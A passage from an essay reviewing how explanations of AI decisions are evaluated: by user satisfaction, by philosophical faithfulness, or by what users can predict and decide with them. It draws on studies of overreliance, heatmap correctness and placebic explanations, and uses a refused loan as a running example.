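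Miller still treats truth as necessary for a good explanation, though not sufficient, and the rules of conversation he borrows from the philosopher Paul Grice include not saying what you believe to be false. His survey also describes ways in which human preferences go wrong. Tania Lombrozo told participants about a patient whose several symptoms could come from either one disease or a combination of diseases. People tended to choose the single disease even when she gave them figures showing that the combination was more likely, though the figures weakened this tendency.

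Miller's practical advice is more permissive than his account of truth. He suggests that designers who want to gain people's trust should consider simplicity, generality and agreement with what people already believe "beside or even above likelihood". Favouring agreement with existing beliefs is risky when those beliefs are wrong. An applicant who expects banks to refuse people for low income would probably accept that reason even if the model had relied on their postcode.

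### Why acceptance became a goal

Miller links the revival of explainable AI to evidence that people were not adopting AI applications, partly because they did not trust them. Acceptance matters because good advice does not help if people ignore it. A physician who disregards a correct warning about a drug interaction leaves the patient as badly off as if the system had missed the interaction. On this view, one purpose of an explanation is to gain acceptance.

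The auditing experiment by Ye and Johnson gave this view early support. They noted that there was little evidence at the time that explanations affected users' confidence in expert systems. Their simulated system offered three types of explanation. A *trace* lists the steps by which the system reached its conclusion, much as MYCIN's answers to WHY did. A *strategy* explanation sets out the system's overall plan for the problem. A *justification* gives the grounds for a step, such as why a certain pattern in the accounts suggests an error. Of the three, justification changed the auditors' attitudes most.

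That makes sense in auditing, where nobody can readily confirm a conclusion and an auditor has little except the reasons to judge it by. Lending may well fit the wider pattern that Ye and Johnson expected. A bank never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid, so a loan officer who reviews refusals has to judge them by the reasons given. But a study of changed attitudes can't show whether the auditors got better at telling sound conclusions from unsound ones, because their acceptance would also have risen if the justifications had made them less critical.

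As more researchers began measuring users' reactions, they needed a standard questionnaire. In *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018), Robert Hoffman and colleagues offered the Explanation Satisfaction Scale. Users rate how far they agree with statements, for example that the explanation is satisfying, has enough detail, seems complete, is useful for their goals, and lets them understand how the system works and judge when to trust it. Every item records the user's impression, so a user can agree that an explanation seems complete without being able to know what it leaves out.

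How well the scale has been validated depends on what "validated" means, which in psychology ranges from experts agreeing that the items make sense to evidence that the scores predict behaviour. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Veinott and colleagues, 2021) calls Hoffman's scales validated, and Hoffman is one of its co-authors. A satisfaction scale should at least separate satisfaction from related attitudes such as trust, but later results from similar items give reason to doubt that users distinguish between them.

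Mueller and colleagues list satisfaction alongside tests of users' knowledge of the system and of how well people and system perform together, and do not treat satisfaction as enough by itself. They also count justified mistrust as a good outcome, because a user who knows where a system fails can avoid relying on it there. They warn that more explanatory material may make people feel a system is trustworthy without improving their understanding of it.

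In experiments with a simulated diagnostic system, Lamia Alam found that explanations affected trust and satisfaction only at critical points, when the system was making errors or changing its diagnosis. An average rating over a whole session could easily hide this effect.

### Simplified accounts that are not strictly true

Developers might object that an explanation simple enough for ordinary users will always be somewhat false. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, calls the philosophical version of this the rationalization objection. The simple model that LIME fits calculates differently from the neural network it explains and sometimes makes different predictions, so critics, including Rudin, conclude that users only think they understand the network.

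Fleisher replies that science would fail the same test. Students who learn Newtonian mechanics gain real understanding of why objects fall, although the theory is less accurate than general relativity. Scientists call such deliberate distortions idealisations, and Fleisher regards explanation models as idealisations of the networks they describe. LIME showed that a classifier used the snow in the background to distinguish wolves from huskies. The simple model behind that explanation did not reproduce the network's calculation, but a developer could learn from it that the classifier would misclassify a husky in the snow.

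Páez (2020), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, makes a similar case with a subway map. The map changes the distances between stations and the positions of the tunnels to make it easier for passengers to find their way, but it must still show the right lines, stations and intersections. Páez borrows the philosopher Catherine Elgin's idea that a model can be "true enough", meaning it departs from the truth only in ways that don't matter for its purpose.

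This defence is a reply to the demand for perfect faithfulness, but it gives much less support to user acceptance as a standard, because both philosophers set conditions that a user's approval cannot satisfy. Páez requires an explanation model to be as faithful as possible, with its limitations fully disclosed. Fleisher requires a high degree of faithfulness and says that understanding is more than the "aha!" feeling. On Fleisher's account, a person understands an outcome if they accept an explanation of it and can also use its information about causes. A satisfaction rating could measure acceptance at most.

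Páez discusses two examples that help show when a false belief is compatible with understanding. An engineer who uses Newtonian physics to investigate a collapsed bridge can understand why it fell, even though the physics is strictly false. A man who thinks vandals burned down his house, when the cause was faulty wiring, does not understand why it burned down. The difference is that the engineer's theory, though slightly inaccurate about everything, still leads to the right cause.

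This gives a usable test for the loan explanation. Telling the applicant that an income of "about £45,000" would have led to an offer, when the exact figure is £44,870, is an idealisation. Leaving out the small effect of the new job is also an idealisation, unless the applicant is about to change jobs again. Citing income when the model relied on postcode is a false explanation, and an applicant who acts on it may work for a pay rise and then be refused again. Fleisher also uses a refused loan to argue that if the bank gives low income as the reason, income should actually have driven the decision.

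Philosophers still disagree about how much an idealised explanation can provide. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, accepts that science has never demanded strict fidelity to the truth, but tries to distinguish idealisations from deceptive "explanations". *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) argues that post-hoc methods can give people objectual understanding, a general grasp of a model, but not explanatory understanding, which on stricter readings requires an account of how the model actually reached its output, not just how it could have. Fleisher, by contrast, defends the methods as a source of explanatory understanding. The answer matters to the applicant, because a general grasp of how the bank's model behaves may not settle why it refused this application.

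The comparison with maps also has a weakness when the judge is an ordinary user. A passenger with a wrong map soon ends up at the wrong station, but someone given a wrong explanation of why their loan was refused may never find out that it was wrong. When they read it, it looks the same as a good simplification.

### Written reasons against highlighted words

A study of fake product reviews shows how much users' approval of an explanation can differ from the evidence that it is faithful. Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, interviewed ten people about how they spot fake reviews. Interviewees trusted reviews that mentioned both good and bad points, for instance, and distrusted ones that kept urging them to buy. The researchers wrote these cues into instructions for ChatGPT, which classified each review as real or fake and gave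 reasons that an ordinary shopper would recognise. They then instructed it to turn those reasons into a convincing, trustworthy explanation in simple language.

The researchers then recruited 166 online shoppers and showed each of them six reviews. Each review appeared with ChatGPT's written explanation and a copy of the review with important words highlighted in colour. The highlighting came from an established feature-attribution method applied to a different classifier. Participants compared the two explanations on a scale from −2 (highlighting much better) to +2 (written explanation much better).

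| What participants compared | Average preference | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 1.33 | 1.27 |
| Understandability | 1.31 | 1.29 |
| Trust | 1.22 | 1.19 |
| Help with the decision | 1.20 | 1.13 |
| Persuasiveness | 1.04 | 1.03 |
| Less mental effort | 0.83 | 0.66 |

The effect size is the average divided by the spread of the ratings, and researchers conventionally call anything above 0.8 large. Participants described the written explanations as clear and logical and the highlighting as arbitrary, although a few liked its speed. The result shows what these shoppers preferred about as clearly as such studies can.

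The study by Naveed and colleagues is much weaker evidence about the quality of the explanations. The researchers say that highlighting suits this task badly, because fake and genuine reviews use much the same words, so the written explanations were compared with a weak alternative. ChatGPT had classified all the reviews correctly, so participants never saw it justify a wrong answer. The six scores also overlapped heavily. Satisfaction and understandability, which the researchers measured partly with items adapted from Hoffman's work, correlated at about 0.99. Participants seem to have formed one overall impression and reported it under several headings, although their ratings of mental effort were somewhat distinct.

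The researchers neither measured faithfulness nor designed the written explanations to achieve it. They intended their instructions to reproduce how users reason about reviews, not the classifier's own logic. Yet one of the three statements used to score understandability was that the explanation made the AI's decision-making more transparent. Participants strongly favoured the written version on the understandability score as a whole.

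Naveed and colleagues describe a dilemma. An explanation formally linked to the model may be unusable, and may even give people a false sense that they have seen inside it, while an explanation that people find useful may have only an uncertain connection to what the model did. They think either kind is dangerous alone, and suggest judging an explanation against both the model's decision procedure and the evidence that people can examine for themselves.

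One of their examples shows how an explanation can give readers evidence to assess without showing them what influenced the model. ChatGPT called a review fake and gave as one reason that the writer said they had bought the toy both as a Christmas present for a daughter and as a birthday present for a son. Readers can find both statements in the review and judge whether they conflict, and some may decide that a parent of two children could honestly have written both. But they can't tell whether the supposed contradiction affected the classification. The researchers therefore recommend testing explanations against the model and also testing whether users can work out why the evidence supports a decision, and contest the decision when it doesn't, though their own experiment included neither kind of test.

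## The case for testing what users can do with an explanation

A third position in the debate is that explanations should be judged by how well people perform tasks with them. The shoppers in the fake-review study said which explanation they preferred, but they never had to use one. The researchers could instead have asked them to predict how ChatGPT would classify the next review, or added some wrong classifications and counted how many the shoppers caught. Supporters of this position agree that an explanation has to work for the people who receive it, but they score those people's answers on such tasks and give their opinions little weight.

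The title of a paper by Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, sums up the idea. They complain that researchers developed most measures of explanation quality with little thought for the end-user. In their experiments, 1,150 people used feature attributions in three realistic scenarios. How much a method helped people understand the system varied widely between scenarios, so one good result is weak evidence that the method will help elsewhere.

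### Predicting what the model will do

In forward simulation, a volunteer might see a loan application with its feature attribution and predict whether the bank's model approved it. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), which tested explanations of a bird-identification model, scored participants' predictions of the model's output separately from their own identification of the bird. A participant can recognise the bird without predicting the model's error, or the reverse.

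The raw score can mislead because volunteers could guess many of the bank's decisions without any explanation, since a low income and heavy debts usually lead to a refusal. Researchers should therefore compare people's predictions with and without explanations, as *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) did for language models' explanations of their own behaviour. The explanation also must not reveal the decision that volunteers are asked to predict. Anyone who reads "income too low for the amount requested" knows that the model refused, but may have learned nothing that would help with the next applicant. One remedy is to let volunteers study some explained decisions and then test them on new applications without explanations.

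In *counterfactual simulation*, the volunteer sees the application, the refusal and the explanation, then predicts what the model would do if one detail, such as the card debt, were different. This is close to what the refused applicant needs to know, which is whether a change they can make, such as paying off the card, would alter the decision.

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) ran both kinds of test on five explanation methods, using text and tabular data. They found clear evidence of a benefit in very few cases. LIME helped people predict the model's outputs on tabular data, and a prototype-based method helped with counterfactual simulation. People's ratings of the explanations did not predict how much the explanations helped them.

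Such experiments are slow and expensive, so some researchers have replaced the volunteers with language models. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that these models can make predictions without using the explanation, in which case a correct prediction is not evidence that the explanation was useful.

### Catching errors and making decisions

Someone who can predict a model perfectly may still not know when it is wrong. Two other kinds of test address this. In *error detection*, people see an output and its explanation and judge whether the output is correct. In *assisted decision-making*, they receive the output as advice and make the final decision, which researchers compare with the truth. Both tests need cases where the truth is known, so they can't use refused loan applicants, because no one knows whether they would have repaid.

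Whether explanations appear to help can depend on the comparison group. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, reviewed earlier experiments that had reported better decisions with explanations. In one, people working alone identified deceptive hotel reviews 51 per cent of the time, and people given AI advice with explanations reached 75 per cent. But the AI alone scored 87 per cent, so leaving the decisions to it would have been more accurate. The AI did better alone than with a human partner in every reviewed experiment where the figures allowed a comparison.

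Comparing explained advice with no advice also mixes the effect of the explanation with the effect of the advice, which would have helped on its own. To isolate the explanation's effect, researchers need a group that receives the AI's advice without an explanation.

### Why following advice is not success

Suppose loan officers review 100 applications with advice from an AI that is right 80 per cent of the time. Without explanations, they accept 90 per cent of its right advice and 40 per cent of its wrong advice. Explanations raise these figures to 95 and 70 per cent.

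| Out of 100 applications | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted (of 80) | 72 | 76 |
| Wrong advice accepted (of 20) | 8 | 14 |
| Total advice accepted | 80 | 90 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 12 | 6 |
| Correct decisions | 84 | 82 |

With the explanations, the officers make two more mistakes per hundred applications. They gain four correct decisions by accepting more right advice, but lose six by accepting more wrong advice (overreliance). Researchers who measured only acceptance would see it rise from 80 to 90 per cent and conclude that the explanations were a success.

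The same calculation works for any yes-or-no decision. If the AI is right with probability *p*, and an explanation raises acceptance of right advice by *r* and of wrong advice by *w*, then

change in correct decisions = *p* × *r* − (1 − *p*) × *w*

In this example, the result is 0.8 × 0.05 − 0.2 × 0.30 = −0.02. If the AI is right 80 per cent of the time, a five-point rise in acceptance of right advice can offset a rise of up to 20 points in acceptance of wrong advice. The same five-point rise can offset more if the AI is more accurate, so the same explanation could improve decisions at one bank and worsen them at another. The formula also treats all mistakes as equally costly, which they rarely are.

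### What explanations do to people's decisions

Bansal and colleagues ran their own experiments with 1,626 people, designed so that the AI was about as accurate as the participants and each could correct the other's mistakes. Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive or negative, or answered logic questions from the American law-school admission test. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its recommendation and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation, either highlighted phrases in the reviews or short written arguments for the logic questions. In the review tasks, participants earned a bonus for scoring above 90 per cent, which they could not do by copying the AI, because it was right 84 per cent of the time.

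On the beer reviews, unaided people scored 82 per cent. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence scored 89 per cent, which was also better than the AI alone. Those who also saw an explanation of the recommended answer scored 88 per cent. The explanations made no significant difference on the other two tasks either.

The overall averages hid two opposite effects. Explaining the recommended answer tended to raise accuracy when the AI was right, but on the beer reviews and logic questions it lowered accuracy when the AI was wrong. On the book reviews, explanations instead improved accuracy by 5 per cent when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could see the AI's mistakes on these reviews for themselves and learned to rely on it less.

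They also tried to reduce overreliance by highlighting evidence for the other answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. Participants then agreed less often with doubtful recommendations, but a person who doubts an answer must still be able to work out the right one. Their accuracy did not rise significantly, even when one of the researchers chose the phrases to highlight.

Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, tested whether people could detect an AI's errors. Each of the 136 participants read eight short passages, each with a question and an AI's answer, and judged whether the answer was correct. Half the answers were wrong, though participants did not know the proportion. They recognised 515 of the 544 correct answers as correct but only 283 of the 544 wrong answers as wrong, so they accepted about half of the AI's mistakes.

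No type of explanation made a significant difference to accuracy. Participants who saw reasons written by ChatGPT were correct 68 per cent of the time, against 73 per cent for people who saw the same questions with no explanation. The best result, 81 per cent, came from the heatmaps that participants rated least helpful, but people with no explanation scored 79 per cent on the same questions. Participants who trusted the AI more tended to perform worse, with a correlation of −0.38. This is partly a result of the design, because half the AI's answers were wrong, which favoured participants who distrusted it. Pafla and colleagues acknowledge that their groups were too small to detect small differences, so the experiment can't show that the explanations had no effect.

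Many decisions are a matter of degree, so a person can follow advice partway. Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues asked 218 people to rate how well six applicants suited a job in insurance and finance (*Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, *International Journal of Human-Computer Studies*, 2026). Participants saw each applicant's CV and an algorithm's suitability score, which was accurate for three applicants and 40 per cent too low for the other three. Half the participants also saw a bar chart of how five facts, such as final grade and English skills, had affected the score.

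Participants who saw charts stayed closer to the inaccurate scores than those who saw none, even though comparing the charts with the CVs should have exposed the errors. One applicant, for example, had an above-average final grade and fluent English, but the chart showed both as counting against them. The charts had little effect when the scores were accurate. Participants with charts felt they understood the algorithm better, averaging 3.04 on a five-point scale against 2.58 for those without, but they did not report trusting it more.

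Hunsicker and colleagues predicted that explanations would make errors more noticeable, but they found the opposite effect. Because this finding came from an exploratory analysis, it needs a study designed to test it. Participants noticed many of the errors, moving about 27 points away from inaccurate scores and 15 points away from accurate ones, but the explanations did not help them notice.

Two other studies help show how general this is. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations written by a language model increased people's reliance on an AI's predictions but not their accuracy. People who saw only the predictions already followed correct ones more often than wrong ones. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) recorded people's answers after they saw the AI's prediction and again after they saw an explanation.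 When the AI was wrong, the explanations did not change people's accuracy, which was 33.67 per cent both times.

### Fraud analysts at work

Most of these participants were doing unfamiliar tasks for small payments, and professionals might use explanations better. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, a paper at the AI conference AAAI. They worked with an online retailer and three professional fraud analysts, who reviewed real past orders that the retailer's model had scored for risk. The analysts could approve an order, decline it or pass it to a senior colleague.

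Jesus and colleagues had earlier studied the same retailer, analysts and explanation methods, and reported that explanations made the analysts significantly more accurate. But half the orders in their study were fraudulent, compared with about 15 per cent of the orders reviewed in practice, and they scored every mistake equally. Amarasinghe and colleagues used the true rate and measured the share of possible revenue lost to wrong decisions. They assumed that declining a genuine order cost 0.8 times its value and approving a fraudulent one cost three times its value.

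They also added two controls. In one, the "explanation" listed features picked at random. In the other, it listed irrelevant details, such as the seconds in the order's timestamp. The analysts reviewed 500 orders under each condition.

| What analysts saw | Average time (seconds) | Accuracy (%) | Revenue lost (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order details only | 79.2 | 76.6 | 9.5 |
| Details and risk score | 51.3 | 82.2 | 8.9 |
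| Plus TreeSHAP explanation | 67.3 | 81.9 | 9.7 |
| Plus TreeInterpreter explanation | 65.6 | 80.9 | 10.0 |
| Plus LIME explanation | 57.7 | 83.2 | 11.6 |
| Plus random features | 56.3 | 82.7 | 9.0 |
| Plus irrelevant details | 62.2 | 81.2 | 9.7 |

The risk score made the analysts faster and more accurate, but barely changed the revenue lost, because they declined fewer genuine orders without catching much more fraud. None of the three real explanation methods improved decisions beyond the score alone, and two of them slowed the analysts by 14 to 16 seconds an order. The analysts nevertheless said "I'm sure" over ten percentage points more often with real explanations than with the score alone. Random and irrelevant explanations did not raise their confidence in this way, so the analysts could evidently tell sensible explanations from senseless ones.

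The sample of three was small, though it included every analyst available for this work. The sequence of conditions was also a weakness. The analysts saw order details first, then scores, then explanations, with the random and irrelevant explanations last, and by then they may have learned to ignore unhelpful material. The study is still good evidence about these methods in this job, and it shows that a more convenient version of the same experiment can produce the opposite conclusion.

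### The combined evidence

Haag's (2026) meta-analysis, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 studies from 27 articles. People who received AI advice with explanations performed 0.52 standard deviations better than people with no help. They performed only 0.09 standard deviations better than people who received the advice alone, a comparison based on 7,706 participants. In Bansal and colleagues' beer-review task, where participants' accuracy had a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points, a benefit of that size would raise accuracy by roughly half a percentage point.

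Even this may overstate the benefit, which was 0.05 and not statistically significant in studies with a low risk of bias, compared with 0.28 in those with a high risk. The benefit did not differ significantly between feature attributions, counterfactuals and explanations by example. Haag measured overall accuracy, so an average near zero could mean that explanations improved decisions when the advice was right and worsened them when it was wrong, as in Bansal and colleagues' experiments. The analysis also left out studies in which people predicted the model's output, so it does not show whether explanations help people make those predictions.

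A poor result on a decision test does not always mean a poor explanation. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two earlier studies by estimating how much useful information the explanations could have added to what people already knew. In the study on detecting deceptive text, all three explanations reliably improved decisions. In the other, people judged whether a text was positive or negative. They could already read the text, so the explanations had almost nothing to add, and even a perfectly faithful one would have failed the test.

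Explanations can also have benefits that a test of single decisions misses. In the two experiments of *Knowing (Not) to Know*, specialists could either make a prediction themselves or delegate it to an AI. Those who first received an explanation of the AI's general logic became better judges of their own ability, so they delegated more often and more effectively.

### Explanations that help people but are false

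The main objection to performance tests is that a false explanation can pass them. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that explains a model's outputs by highlighting parts of a text. It highlights random content words when the output is right and random punctuation marks when the output is wrong. Users find the highlighted punctuation unconvincing and reject the output, so they make better decisions with the system than without it. Yet the highlighting has nothing to do with how the model reached its outputs.

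Nobody would build such a system, because a designer who knew when the model was wrong could correct it. But the argument does not depend on such an extreme case. Explanations would help users even if they had only a slight tendency to look more sensible when the model is right.

Decision tests therefore measure how useful an explanation is for a particular task, and a false explanation can be useful if it signals when the model is likely to be wrong. It might help a loan officer decide which refusals to recheck, but a developer who took it literally would look for a fault in how the model handles commas. If an explanation helps only by signalling likely errors, a confidence score could do the same job without making false claims about the model's reasoning. This is a good reason to give the comparison group a confidence score, as Bansal and colleagues did.

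Prediction tests are less vulnerable to this problem, but they can still fail. Jacovi and Goldberg list forward simulation among the ways researchers assess faithfulness, because users' predictions based on an explanation can be compared with the model's output. Yet the hypothetical system they describe could pass the simplest version of this test. Suppose a volunteer has noticed that the system highlights only punctuation when the model is wrong. If the volunteer then sees an obviously negative film review with only punctuation highlighted, they will correctly predict that the model labelled it "positive".

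The trick fails when volunteers must predict an output without seeing an explanation of it. They might study explained reviews and then predict the model's outputs on new reviews, or on altered versions of ones they have seen. Random highlighting doesn't help them predict what will happen if someone deletes the word "tedious".

Even then, an explanation can support good predictions for the wrong reason, as Rudin's example of race and COMPAS showed. If the bank's model relies on postcode, volunteers who believe it relies on income will still predict most of its decisions correctly, because income and postcode tend to be correlated. To expose the mistake, researchers have to choose a case where the two don't match, for instance by raising the applicant's income to £45,000 without changing the postcode. The volunteers will predict an offer, but the model will refuse again.

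## Whether users' ratings follow the quality of an explanation

Prediction and decision tests take far more time and money than a questionnaire. If people rated the most accurate and most useful explanations highest, researchers could skip the tests, and user acceptance would be a fair measure of quality. The dispute between the three positions therefore depends heavily on how closely ratings follow quality.

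Hase and Bansal found no link between users' ratings and the quality of an explanation, but the five methods they compared also looked different, so participants may have been reacting to the format. A more direct test would keep the format the same and vary only the explanation's accuracy.

### Heatmaps with errors of a known size

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* with 200 people, all of whom had at least a bachelor's degree. Participants predicted whether an AI would label wavy lines on a chart "Class A" or "Class B". The researchers had added a peak (Class A) or a valley (Class B) to each line, taking up 15 per cent of its length. The rest of the line wandered at random and had peaks and valleys of similar size, so participants could not easily pick out the important one by eye. A heatmap over the line marked the part that had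 led to the AI's decision. It used the same colours for peaks and valleys, so participants still had to look at the line underneath to work out the answer.

Everyone practised on 20 lines and saw the AI's label after each prediction. They then predicted the labels of 20 more lines without feedback. The share of these later predictions that were correct measured understanding, and guessing would give about 0.5. Afterwards, participants described the pattern they thought the AI used and rated five statements from an adapted Explanation Satisfaction Scale.

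The four groups differed only in how faithful their heatmaps were, which Baer and colleagues call correctness. In one group, the heatmap sat exactly over the added peak or valley. For the others, the researchers slid it sideways until only 85, 70 or 55 per cent of the highlighted region still covered the right place, an error that the heatmap's appearance did not reveal.

| Correctness of the heatmap | Average prediction accuracy | Participants who named the right rule |
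|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.690 | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 0.625 | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 0.544 | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 0.525 | 2 of 48 |

Accuracy was clearly lower at 70 and 55 per cent correctness than at 100. There was little further difference between 70 and 55 per cent, and the data rule out an extra drop of ten percentage points or more. The comparison between 100 and 85 per cent was inconclusive, because the data fit anything from a fall of about 15 points to a slight rise.

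With fully correct heatmaps, individual scores varied widely around the average. Some participants predicted almost every label correctly, and others did no better than guessing. As correctness fell, the high scores disappeared, and nobody got more than three-quarters of the labels right with heatmaps that were 70 or 55 per cent correct.

The ratings fell much less. With fully correct heatmaps, 59 per cent of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 40 per cent at 70 per cent correctness and 37 per cent at 55 per cent correctness. In the fully correct group, 23 of the 51 participants (45 per cent) predicted at least 16 of the 20 labels, so the share who said they understood was only somewhat too high. Nobody in the two worst groups predicted that many, although nearly two in five said they understood.

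A researcher who compared the average ratings would at least have ranked the best heatmap above the worst, though this ranking is a little uncertain because, with about 50 people per group, the 22-point gap has a margin of error of about 19 points. Such a comparison would also be little help to a developer who has only one explanation method and no perfect version to compare it with. If 40 per cent of users say they understand, the developer can't tell whether any of them do.

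### Which participants knew that they understood

Even if ratings were too high on average, they could still show which people understood the AI, provided those people gave higher ratings than everyone else. But none of the five ratings had an average correlation above 0.24 with prediction accuracy across the four groups (0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match in rank order). The ratings correlated much more strongly with each other, at 0.65 to 0.83. As with the shoppers who judged fake reviews, people seem to have formed one general impression and based all five ratings on it.

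The results changed when Baer and colleagues analysed each group separately. In the group shown fully correct heatmaps, the correlations between ratings and accuracy ranged from 0.28 to 0.43, whereas in the other three groups most were near zero. This was partly unavoidable, because almost everyone in the two worst groups was guessing, so their accuracy varied little. But the 85 per cent group included both good and poor predictors, and most of their ratings had little relation to their accuracy.

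The researchers also divided the fully correct group into those who predicted at least 16 labels and those who did not. Ratings still had a weak to moderate relationship with accuracy (0.21 to 0.33) among the better predictors, but none among the rest. If this is right, ratings are less informative about the people who most need help.

These correlations came from exploratory analyses of small groups. In a sample of 51 people, a correlation of 0.28 is only just distinguishable from zero, so the difference between the groups needs a new study designed to test it.

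### Right predictions from the wrong rule

Of the 23 people who predicted well with fully correct heatmaps, only 12 named the peaks and valleys when asked what the AI was using. Nine named something else, such as the line's overall trend, and two gave no pattern. Luck is unlikely to explain their scores, since someone guessing would get 16 or more out of 20 only about six times in a thousand.

Some of them may have learned to match the shape under the heatmap to a label without being able to state the rule. Others may have worked out how to use the heatmap while holding a false belief about the AI. A single written question can't separate these possibilities. The answers were also hard to classify, and the two researchers who coded them independently at first disagreed on 27 of the 200. Conversely, in the 85 per cent group, only eight of the 17 people who named the right rule predicted at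 least 16 labels, perhaps because a brief mention of "peaks" was enough to count as correct.

The example of income and postcode showed that this is a problem for prediction tests as well as for ratings. Baer and colleagues treat prediction and the ability to explain the rule as separate parts of understanding.

Another 23 people, across all four groups, wrote only about the highlighted areas and never mentioned the line. They may not have understood what the heatmap was for. If so, a more correct heatmap would not have helped them.

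### The limits of a simulated AI

Baer and colleagues wrote the rule themselves and presented its results as an AI's decisions, because they had to know the right answer to set a heatmap at exactly 70 per cent correctness. This gave them control over the experiment, but the absence of a real AI limits how far the results apply.

Every error was a single block of colour in slightly the wrong place. Real methods may spread importance over irrelevant features or miss the same feature every time, and people might find those errors easier or harder to notice. A developer also can't treat 70 per cent as a danger level for other metrics, because deletion and comprehensiveness scores don't measure overlap with a known region.

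The simulated AI was also never wrong, so a heatmap that accurately showed what the AI relied on showed the right evidence for the task too. The experiment therefore could not include a case like the pneumonia model that treated asthma as a sign of lower risk.

The wavy lines meant nothing to participants, so they had no expectation of where the heatmap should be. A physician or a loan officer would have such expectations about explanations in their own work. The experiment shows that people often fail to notice an inaccurate explanation when they have nothing to compare it with. It doesn't measure how strongly a plausible but inaccurate explanation would appeal to them. Because every group saw a heatmap, it also can't show whether the worst heatmaps misled people or were merely useless.

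### Explanations with no information in them

A *placebic explanation* has the form of an explanation but gives no information about the reasons for a decision. If people rate them as highly as real explanations, their ratings can't be measuring what they learned.

The idea comes from *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978). An experimenter approached 120 people at a university photocopier and asked to use it first. The experimenter gave some people no reason, some a real one ("because I'm in a rush"), and some an empty one ("because I have to make copies"). The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and big if the experimenter had more.

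| Reason for the request | Agreed to a small favour | Agreed to a big favour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 24% |
| Empty | 93% | 24% |
| Real | 94% | 42% |

The right-hand column shows that the empty reason had no effect when the favour was big. People often overlook this when they retell the experiment as proof that any reason works as well as a good one. A post on a Columbia University statistics blog, *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), adds that each of the small-favour figures comes from only 15 or 16 people. With both sizes of favour combined, agreement was 37.5 per cent with no reason, 50 per cent with the empty one and 62.5 per cent with the real one, so the empty reason had half the effect of the real one.

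Folkes did not reproduce the result in a partial replication, *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984). People complied less when the reason was "because I don't want to wait" than when it was "because I feel really sick", so they were evidently paying attention to the reason. Langer and colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not. If so, a refused applicant, who has a lot at stake, may read the bank's letter more critically than a busy loan officer reads the forty explanations on file.

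Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) brought the idea of placebic explanations to explainable AI in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*. They gave people a prototype app that recommended food, with real explanations, placebic ones or none, and concluded that placebic explanations may produce levels of trust similar to real ones. This conclusion is tentative because the study had 30 participants for three groups, and a study of that size can reliably detect only very large differences.

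A larger experiment used chess. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, had online workers solve practice puzzles about two tactics: the fork, which attacks two pieces at once, and the pin. After a mistake, an AI agent recommended the best move. One group saw only the move. Another also saw a placebic explanation, such as "This move is the most advantageous", and a third saw an informative one, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". Participants then solved test puzzles without help, and the researchers scored each solution as

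score = 1 ÷ √(number of moves × number of seconds)

The group with informative explanations averaged 0.129 and the group with placebic ones 0.102, a statistically significant difference. Those scores correspond to solving a two-move puzzle in about 30 and 48 seconds, respectively. The group without explanations averaged 0.110, which did not differ significantly from the informative group's score.

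The groups' ratings, however, did not differ significantly on satisfaction with the practice session, satisfaction with the agent or the perceived power of its explanations. A researcher who had only the questionnaire would have had no reason to prefer the informative explanations.

Neither kind of explanation produced significantly higher satisfaction than no explanation. In their abstract, Shymanski and colleagues present the study as demonstrating that most explanations raise satisfaction, whatever their quality, but in their discussion they acknowledge that the data do not support this hypothesis. They suggest that the explanations may have annoyed people because the rest of the screen blurred whenever one appeared.

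They also treat the lack of a significant difference between placebic and informative explanations as evidence that people found them equally satisfying. A non-significant result shows only that the study did not detect a difference. With just over 30 respondents in each of these groups, it would have missed a difference of half a standard deviation about half the time. To show that two ratings are practically equal, researchers have to choose a margin in advance and show that the true difference is smaller.

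In a follow-up, *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), Shymanski, Brue and Sen asked 189 people to choose the best age for imaginary Americans to start claiming their state pension. An informative explanation might point out that someone with a long lifespan should claim later to get larger monthly payments, while a placebic one just repeated that claiming at 70 would pay the most. On the test, people who had seen informative explanations were off by an average of 2.52 years, compared with 3.05 for those who had seen placebic explanations and 2.87 for those who had seen none.

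The researchers set the equivalence margin at half a point on a seven-point scale. Satisfaction with the agent met this standard narrowly (*p* = 0.048). For satisfaction with the practice session and for perceived explanatory power, they could establish neither a difference nor equivalence. Explanations again did not significantly raise satisfaction with the practice session. The two experiments give good evidence that ratings can fail to reflect a difference in what people learned, weaker evidence that people like empty explanations just as much, and no evidence that people prefer an empty explanation to none.

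### Preferences that change with the task

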